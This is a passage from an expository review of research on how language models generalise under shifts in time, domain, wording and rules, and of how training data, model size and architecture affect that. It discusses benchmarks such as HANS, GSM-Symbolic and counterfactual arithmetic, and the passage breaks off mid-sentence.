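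Text written after a model's training cutoff combines two kinds of shift. New words and topics change p(x), while events change p(y | x), because a question such as "Who is the prime minister?" can have different answers in different years. Adding the date to the prompt makes the question clear but does not supply the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models were worse at predicting text from after their training period, and that making the models larger did not solve the problem. Outdated training data matters less for a system that can search the web, but only if the system detects that its own information may be out of date.

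### Which remedies work?

Many training methods aim to make a model less sensitive to its domain. *WILDS* compares three of them with ordinary training:

- CORAL penalises differences between domains in the average and spread of the model's internal features.
- IRM penalises features that would need a different classifier in each domain.
- Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss.

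| Test | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Amazon reviews, 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Python names in new repositories | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group of comments by 14 points, but it remained far below the 92.2% average for ordinary training. CORAL and IRM helped on the comments only because the researchers' versions also showed the model more examples from small groups. None of the methods helped with new reviewers or new repositories. A likely reason is that the test comments mention the same identities as the training comments, so improving accuracy on a group in training also improves it in the test. The test reviewers don't appear in the training data, so improving accuracy on the worst-off reviewers in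 training does little for them.

Other comparisons also found little or no benefit from specialised methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of them on seven image datasets. Yuan and colleagues tested five methods on BOSS and found no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues found no benefit from two methods designed to make language models more robust.

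Continued pretraining on text from the new domain has a larger measured effect when the model has seen little of that domain. In the programming languages Gleam and MoonBit, it raised accuracy from about 1% to nearly 15%. This method reduces the shift by adding the new domain to the training data, but doesn't make the model better at handling shifts. It also requires enough text from the domain and needs repeating as the domain changes.

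Retrieval, which finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, is easier to keep current. The model can then read a fact instead of recalling it, which is usually easier. Balesni and colleagues' two-hop experiments give some indirect support for this, because their models could combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt but not when they had learned them from separate training documents. Retrieval can supply the name of a new prime minister, but it is less suited to differences in style or judgement. For example, a model would need to see a new reviewer's earlier ratings to predict how many stars that person will give.

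## Do answers hold when wording, details or familiar rules change?

A change too small to count as a new domain can still make a model fail. If a model relies on a shortcut, an edit that breaks the shortcut will reveal that reliance, even if the new text looks ordinary. Researchers found the clearest early examples in natural language inference, a task that uses pairs of sentences in which the first is called the premise and the second the hypothesis.

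### Answering without the premise

To build SNLI, a large inference dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. One premise was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Workers could quickly write a contradiction by adding "not", or a hypothesis that may or may not be true by adding a purpose, such as "to help provide for her family".

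In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. The classifier could do better because the way people wrote the hypotheses left clues to the label, which the researchers call annotation artefacts. For example, "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were more common in hypotheses labelled as contradictions, "cat" probably because many of the photos described in the premises showed dogs.

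They then divided the test questions into those this classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, DIIN, a strong inference model of the time, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Deleting the examples the classifier got right would not necessarily help, because if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word becomes a clue to the other two labels.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by language models, so using models as writers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not" and "nobody" were still among the strongest clues to contradiction.

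### HANS

Other shortcuts use the premise, but only superficially. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test built around three of them.

| Shortcut: assume the premise implies… | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
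| any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested whether four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, used a shortcut: assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the same words. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would score 50%.

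Little in the training data discouraged these shortcuts. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples supported the first and only 261 contradicted it. BERT got every pair like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" wrong, although other tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT had the relevant knowledge but had not learned from MultiNLI that it mattered for inference.

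Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set, about 8% of its original size, fixed most of the failures. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the additions, BERT handled certain of those types well but scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the other passive examples, that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

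### Three ways to change a question

Even when researchers cannot inspect a model's training data, they can look for shortcuts by changing a familiar question and checking whether the model's answer changes when it should.

| Change | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Add 47 and 35. | 82 |
| Rewording | What do 47 and 35 come to? | 82 |
| Irrelevant detail | Add 47 and 35. Ann wrote the 35 in smaller handwriting. | 82 |
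| New rule | Add 47 and 35 in base 9. | 83 |

In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten. Seven plus five is one nine with three left over, so the last digit is 3 and the 1 carries. The first digit is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

These changes reveal different mistakes. A model that uses every detail in a question may answer wrongly when one is irrelevant, while a model that repeats the usual answer will be wrong only when the rule changes.

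*FormInv* (2026) tests models on reworded mathematical theorems. One of its measures is the share of theorems that a model gets right in every equivalent wording. On a harder set of 100 theorems, the two reasoning models tested, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the least affected by wording.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The new numbers change the answer but not the method. Their second test, GSM-NoOp, is the best-known test with irrelevant details. It adds a detail that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

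In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
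| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding an irrelevant detail to a question also lowered accuracy. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without that detail, the models Mirzadeh and colleagues highlighted did not recover the lost accuracy, though some weaker ones improved. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They cited *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) as earlier evidence that models are fragile on simple tasks.

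### Is the GSM-Symbolic evidence sound?

The small drops in the third column of the table are weak evidence. Contamination with the original questions could explain them, and some may be noise. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent tests. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova and colleagues, ICLR Blogposts) makes a similar statistical objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under that paper's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions and doubt that extensive significance testing adds much.

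*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models with a method that treats all versions of a question as related. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

The eight models did not all fail for the same reason. Phi-2 had no significant drop when it wrote a short program instead of calculating in text, which suggests that arithmetic was its main difficulty. Długosz and colleagues could find an explanation other than learned patterns for all but two of the models. All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

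None of this explains the results with irrelevant details, which Długosz and colleagues did not study. The drops in the table range from 15 to 63 points, too large to dismiss as noise. A better objection is that some of the questions are ambiguous. In one, the model must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation is meant to be ignored, but a reader could reasonably take the question to be about the items left over, since there is otherwise no reason to mention the donation. The kiwi problem does not have this ambiguity. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from ambiguity.

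### Base 9 and rearranged chess pieces

When a rule changes, a model has to set aside a familiar answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this with 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in a "counterfactual" form with different rules. In the counterfactual forms, models had to add in other bases, run Python programs in which lists are numbered from one instead of zero, and judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. White can normally start by moving a knight to f3, but after the swap neither white knight can reach that square in one move.

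GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 usually did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the usual ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check that a model had understood the new rule, Wu and colleagues asked an easier question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the instructions cannot explain most of its failures. Showing GPT-4 as many as 16 solved additions in the prompt narrowed the gap between the usual and new rules but did not close it.

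Models may do worse when the rules change because the new task is harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and that naming a note from a melody in a new key may take two steps instead of one. But difficulty doesn't explain well why all the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, since base 16 needs six extra digit symbols and base 11 only one. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen far more examples of them.

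Some later models had the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose rules contradicted what the models had memorised. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the seven-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the three-billion-parameter one. In their written reasoning, the models reverted to the memorised facts.

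Much stronger models can still fail on unfamiliar questions about familiar rules. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 12 problems about which moves could have led to a given chess position. It failed to produce the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts, and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Some responses treated a piece that was temporarily in the way as a permanent obstacle. Pricope suspects that the web contains few explanations of this kind of reasoning. But the problems may also be hard in themselves, as with the esoteric programming languages.

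### Humanity's First Exam

The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) covers rewording, false premises and altered puzzles, along with many other easy tasks. The researchers wrote new questions modelled on failures that people had shared on social media. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. For each question, at least one of several leading models had to fail at least once, and at least three of four people had to answer correctly. The researchers then wrote variants with different names, order or layout but the same logic. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include an image.

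Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. The table shows the five best, the best Claude model and the weakest model. For credit in the last column, a model must answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times in a row.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question, all correct | Sixteen attempts across a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
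| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models average 86% in the last column. All five solved at least one question in every family, so they rarely lacked the skill altogether.

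Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a changed puzzle or accepted a false premise. That is less than 1% of all attempts, although the rate must be higher on questions that contain such a change or premise. These percentages are approximate because another language model identified the causes of the errors from one failed response for each model and question.

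These scores do not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers chose questions that models had got wrong. However, they did not base that choice on the mistakes of most models in the final test, since 16 of the 18 came out after the questions were written.

### Why does consistency fall faster than accuracy?

Small error rates add up over repeated attempts. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of getting ten answers in a row right, and a 61% chance of getting 16 right.

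Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance of k correct answers in a row from n attempts, of which c were correct:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has an accuracy of 83%. Its score for four correct answers in a row is only C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a family gives the family's score.

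The best models did better than the 61% that independent errors would predict, because their errors clustered on particular questions. This was clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Its score fell further, to 92.4%, when it also had to answer three close variants correctly. Other models' answers varied more between attempts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every attempt and half from questions it sometimes got right.

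Repeating a question and taking the most common answer could therefore correct many occasional slips, but would do almost nothing for Astra.

It is less clear why models fail one variant of a question but answer the others correctly. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one question, and different models often failed the same one. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. Together, the 18 models failed 78 of 108 attempts at it, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined. The researchers had checked that all four questions followed the same logic. But people answered only the original question in each family, so the variant may be harder for people too.

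### Do people stay consistent?

People also make mistakes on these tests. On the original questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single attempt. The average was 80.3% before the researchers removed every question that fewer than three of four people solved. The participants worked without calculators or other tools, and many of their errors were slips, such as missing a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. Some errors resembled the models', as when three of four people named a real treaty in answer to a question about an event that never happened.

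However, people and models often do badly on different tasks. People scored lowest on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and had some of their highest scores on counting objects and reading text in images, where models did poorly. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

The pattern of errors can be more informative than average accuracy. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with the 92% an earlier study found on MultiNLI. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the shortcut gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), while the models were nearly perfect in the first case and nearly always wrong in the second. The crowd workers therefore found the sentences difficult but did not rely on the same shortcuts as the models.

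Wu and colleagues suspect that people under time pressure would also do worse when the rules change, but could adapt if they had long enough to think. They did not test this. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistently people answer, either. A fair comparison would be difficult because a person who answers four versions of a question will remember the earlier ones, whereas the models started each attempt with no memory of the others.

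## Which properties of the training data help models generalise?

Training data can differ in amount, diversity, coverage and frequency. Suppose a model learns to name the colour and shape of objects in pictures. More pictures of red squares increase the amount of data, while new colours and shapes increase its diversity. Coverage improves when each colour appears with more of the shapes. Frequency is how often each colour, shape or pairing occurs. A larger web crawl usually changes all four at once, so comparing a small corpus with a large one can't show which change helped the model generalise.

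### More examples or more kinds of example?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the amount of training data from its diversity and coverage by training image models on some pairings of two properties and testing them on the rest. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other property. With n = 4 and k = 2, the models trained on 8 of the 16 possible pairs and were tested on the other 8. Adding more values and more pairings improved accuracy on unseen pairs, but adding more pictures of the same pairs did not.

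With enough diversity, the networks represented each pair as a sum of two vectors, one for colour and one for shape. A model with this structure can work out a new pair from familiar ones:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

Uselis and colleagues prove that two pairings per value are then enough for a model to handle all the other pairings. They chose the version of each model with the best test score, which makes success easier, so their finding that extra pictures did not help is especially convincing. Moisio and colleagues found a similar pattern in language, where adding new kinds of noun phrase helped but adding more sentences of the old kinds did not.

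### Seven million arithmetic programs

Voigt and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and changed which examples it contained. The model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a program that reproduces them. The programs take a single number, x, and use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponentials, logarithms and square roots. The researchers enumerated all programs with up to six operators and kept about seven million after removing duplicates and programs with too few valid outputs.

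The researchers measured the distance between programs in both form and behaviour. To compare form, they broke each program's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces and compressed the result into 32 numbers. To compare behaviour, they ran each program on a fixed set of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and compressed these into 32 numbers too. Two programs are close in form or behaviour if their numbers for that measure are similar.

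They then drew three training sets of one million programs each. The first was spread evenly over forms and the second over behaviours. The third, called "diverse", sampled from the distinct behaviours and included different ways of writing the same function. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt.

| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Form test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over forms | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
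| Spread over behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The model trained on the diverse set scored about 19% outside its own distribution, compared with about 10% for the model trained on varied behaviours. Its advantage over the model trained on varied forms was smaller, and the model trained on varied behaviours was much better on its own kind of test. All three sets have the same support, so this experiment tests only a change in how often examples appear.

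The name "diverse" is also misleading. Programs in that set cluster around common forms and behaviours, while the other two sets were designed to include more unusual ones. The result could therefore reflect dense coverage of common programs as much as diversity.

To test models outside the support, Voigt and colleagues trained them on programs near the centre of each space and tested them on the outermost 20%. Accuracy on new behaviours was 13.1% both inside and outside the training region. On new forms, it fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of over 30%, and allowing ten attempts did not close the gap. No model was trained on the outer programs for comparison, so they may simply be harder. But the diverse model did well on a test with many unusual forms, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

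The training set could also contain a differently written program that behaved the same as a test program, and the model could score by reproducing it. When the researchers kept only one program per behaviour and cut the training set to 100,000 examples, the best score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Do small experiments predict what large models do?

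Voigt and colleagues suggest that commercial models may score highly on programming benchmarks because most problems are close to some example in their web-scale training data. Their experiment is too limited to establish this, because the networks had at most eight layers and wrote no chain of thought, and the programs had no loops. The percentages they report, in particular, are unlikely to carry over to large models.

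A pattern from a small experiment is more convincing if it also appears in a large model. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, looked for such a pattern in questions like "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" France appears about three times as often as Brazil in their corpus, although Brazil is about 15 times as large. The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of web text, replacing a small share of the text with correct comparisons.

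When comparisons made up 0.1% of the training data, the models went through three phases. They first tended to choose the country that appeared more often in the data, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct one. With 0.01%, they never reached the third phase. In a separate experiment where all countries appeared about equally often, the first phase was much weaker and correct answers emerged sooner.

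OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained only on natural text, went through the same phases in the same order, although not every phase appeared for every task and size. This is good evidence that small experiments can reveal how frequency affects learning, but not that they can predict the best data mixture for a large model. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) warns that conclusions about mixtures may not carry over.

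### How much does frequency matter for facts and numbers?

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to frequency by comparing GPT-style models' accuracy with how often terms appeared in their pretraining corpus. On some numerical tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of terms than for the least frequent tenth. If a model had learned a general procedure for arithmetic, its accuracy should not depend so heavily on which numbers it is given. However, the finding is a correlation, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons.

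Researchers can test whether a property of the training data affects generalisation by changing the data and retraining the model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited part of a model's pretraining data and repeated that part of training. When they removed passages that contained both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", the model learned fewer facts but still learned some.

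Other evidence suggests that counting joint mentions is not enough. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. It got 20.5% right. A second model, trained without the sentences containing both names and many containing only one, scored only 3.2 points lower. The first model answered 261 facts correctly that the second got wrong, but filtering helped with some others by removing wrong answers from the training data. For example, a model that rarely sees "Warsaw" is less likely to name it as the Czech capital.

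*LMEnt* (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model was more accurate on a fact when the text named both of the fact's entities together instead of referring to them indirectly, such as with pronouns. It also found that how often a fact appeared did not alone determine whether the model learned or forgot it.

### Which documents does a model draw on when it reasons?

A model may need to see a fact stated, but for reasoning it could be enough to see the method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used to find indirect evidence for grammar. Retraining the model without each document would be exact but is impractical for millions of documents, so the method estimates the effect from the trained model:

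I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of its answer, and L(z, θ) is its loss on document z. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so training on z pushes the weights the opposite way. H contains the second derivatives of the overall training loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the push into an estimated change in the weights, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Multiplying by ∇f then converts that into a change in the answer's log-probability.

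Ruis and colleagues ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, writing out its steps for the maths. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 |
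|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For maths questions, the documents that influenced the models' answers often showed a method. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, they included code and textbook problems that use the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, while the answers to most factual questions drew on separate documents. This suggests that the models had learned a procedure from many examples, and they would need such a procedure to answer a question with new numbers.

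### How reliable are influence estimates?

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. H is also too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. Ruis and colleagues sampled only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, ignored fine-tuning, and left out the weights used for attention. Their sample could have missed the most important documents for reasoning if those documents are very rare. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those answers ranked low.

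Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on cases where retraining had shown which data mattered. They chose facts and grammatical patterns that a model learned from the full corpus but not from a filtered one, and checked whether the ten sentences ranked as most influential came from the removed data. Up to 86% of these sentences did for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 35% did for facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, and 19% mentioned both.

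If an answer is missing from a ranking, that is therefore weak evidence that the model did not learn from it. The contrast between facts and maths is more convincing, because the same method found far more answers for facts than for maths. But the method's reliability varied between kinds of question in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, and their models were much smaller than Cohere's.

Retraining without the influential documents is a stronger check. Dai and colleagues did this for grammar and found that removing influential sentences that lacked a construction could hurt performance more than removing the same number of sentences that contained it. Ruis and colleagues ran a similar check only on fine-tuning data.

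### Does code improve reasoning?

Code was overrepresented both among the documents that most increased the likelihood of the maths answers and among those that most decreased it. Earlier studies had reported that adding code to pretraining improves reasoning in general. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* by pretraining models with and without "pure" code, meaning standalone programs without explanations. Both versions kept documents that mix code with text and used the same total number of training tokens.

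Pure code improved programming but lowered maths scores by 14.4% on average. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced some of the maths data with more structured maths texts that set out their intermediate steps.

| Maths benchmark | Effect of pure code | Effect of more structured maths |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% | +23.2% |
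| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |

Removing code made room for more of everything else, including maths, so the first column compares code with the text that replaced it and does not show that code damages mathematical ability. In the second experiment, the structured texts were also much longer than ordinary maths samples, which may have contributed to the gains.

Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from documents mixing code and ordinary text, since some had counted web formats such as HTML and Markdown as code. This would fit Ruis and colleagues' results, in which StackExchange, a programming site where people explain code in ordinary language, supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents as expected by chance.

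Training on code can also improve one kind of common sense and harm another. In *The Magic Correlations*, one-billion-parameter models trained on a larger share of code did worse on two tests of physical common sense and somewhat better on social reasoning. The study compared only three shares of code, from 25% to 45%, but Zhao and colleagues also found small losses on the same two physical tests.

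### Synthetic data

The benefit of synthetic data, which is generated by programs or other models, also depends on the data it is mixed with. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters. With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary pages, and training on generated textbooks alone was worse. The study measured how well models predict text, which may not match how well they perform on new tasks.

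*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026) tested how synthetic tasks in the training data affect programming skill. Ordinary Python made up 70% of the data, and the other 30% combined programming instructions with 12 synthetic tasks, such as search and planning, in varying proportions. After identical fine-tuning, models trained without synthetic tasks solved 19.5% of programming problems within 20 attempts. The score was 22.6% when synthetic tasks filled a quarter of that 30%, but 15.9% when they filled all of it, slightly below the 16.5% for ordinary Python alone.

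The models learned most of the synthetic tasks easily, so ease of learning was a poor guide to transfer. An automatic method that gave more weight to data with the fastest expected improvement reduced the programming instructions to less than 5% of the variable part of the training mixture. Models trained with this method scored 2.4 to 11.0 points lower than those trained on comparable fixed mixtures. Part of the benefit of the programming instructions may come from repetition, because fine-tuning used the same dataset.

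### Do broader data only enlarge the training distribution?

Broader data may help simply because they include examples closer to the test. CLIP's success with sketches depended heavily on the sketches in its training data, and Voigt and colleagues' models did best on unfamiliar programs that were close to a training example. If this is the only benefit, broader data widen the range of inputs a model can handle but don't improve its performance outside that range.

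The image experiments are evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Uselis and colleagues kept the test pairs out of training even as they added other pairs, so the models were not just handling cases that had been added to the training data. Training data that resembles the test also does not guarantee good results. Of the corpora Kang and colleagues compared, ordinary web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to those of the tests, but it did not give the best results.

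*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or maths improved the later training. The abstract data had none of the subject matter of the later text, so they could not have helped by supplying facts about it, but they may have shared useful structure with it.

None of this rules out a subtler version of the objection, that new training examples bring the training data closer to a test item even if the item stays outside the support. Voigt and colleagues' programs could help to test this. Researchers could train one model on a broad set of programs and another on a narrow set of the same size, then compare them on programs equally far from each model's nearest training example. If the model trained on the broad set still did better, closeness to the nearest example could not explain its advantage.

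## What do model size, architecture and longer reasoning change?

Besides changing the training data, developers can make a model larger, change its architecture, or let it reason for longer before it answers. All of these can raise scores on shifted data, but a higher score may only mean that the model has improved overall.

### Do larger models generalise better?

Larger models usually score higher on unfamiliar data, but they score higher on familiar data too. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports that a method of training on school maths raised scores on science questions in several languages by 2.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 4.3% for one with 7 billion and 4.7% for one with 14 billion. This does not show that a larger model would do better than a smaller one equally good at the maths.

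Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, made that kind of comparison with over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They measured each model's loss on general web text, L₁, and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, L₂. Models trained on the same corpus followed a curve of the form

L₂ ≈ K (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that training on that corpus could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Larger models were further along the curve, but size did not shift the curve itself. A small model and a large one with the same loss on web text therefore had about the same loss on the benchmarks. This resembles accuracy on the line, where most changes to a classifier move it along a single trend.

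Changing the corpus did shift the curve. The table shows average benchmark loss (lower is better) for models with about 420 million parameters. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. In each row, the two models had the same loss on new text from the corpus they were trained on.

| Training corpus | Llama | Mamba |
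|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted version | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

These results come from small models answering ordinary benchmark questions without written reasoning, and may not apply to longer inputs or new combinations. In Redhardt and colleagues' work, for example, larger networks generalised better to new combinations, provided the training tasks covered the individual parts well.

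Size does not guarantee success on simple tasks either. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave five large pretrained models 17 kinds of task with reasoning switched off. Each prompt described the task and included three solved examples. At the largest input size, 128, no model reached the 90% pass mark except on two tasks: checking whether a symbol occurs in a string and whether a graph contains a given connection. None of the five could reliably tell whether a string had more 1s than 0s. Small transformers trained on that task with up to 32 symbols could still do it with 256. They had many training examples, which evidently mattered more here than size.

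*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why larger models generalise better. Its bounds imply that the gap between a model's loss on its training text and on new text shrinks with scale. But the new text comes from the same distribution as the training text, so the bounds do not cover distribution shift.

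Language models may not have a single ability to generalise that scale could improve. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2 and OPT models on several shifted datasets during fine-tuning, then removed the part of each score that in-domain performance could explain. The remaining scores on two shifted datasets could correlate positively or negatively, depending strongly on the model.

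### Can validation loss predict ability?

Developers often track training with validation loss, the loss on held-out text from the same sources as the training data. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, show that this measure becomes unreliable when the training mixture changes. When they switched the data partway through training, the relation between validation loss and benchmark scores changed abruptly.

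Their alternative is to measure loss on synthetic texts about the skills that benchmarks test. A language model extracts concepts from benchmark questions, and a search finds web text about each one. Another model discards irrelevant results, and the rest become new explanations and exercises. A curve then converts the loss L on these texts into a predicted score:

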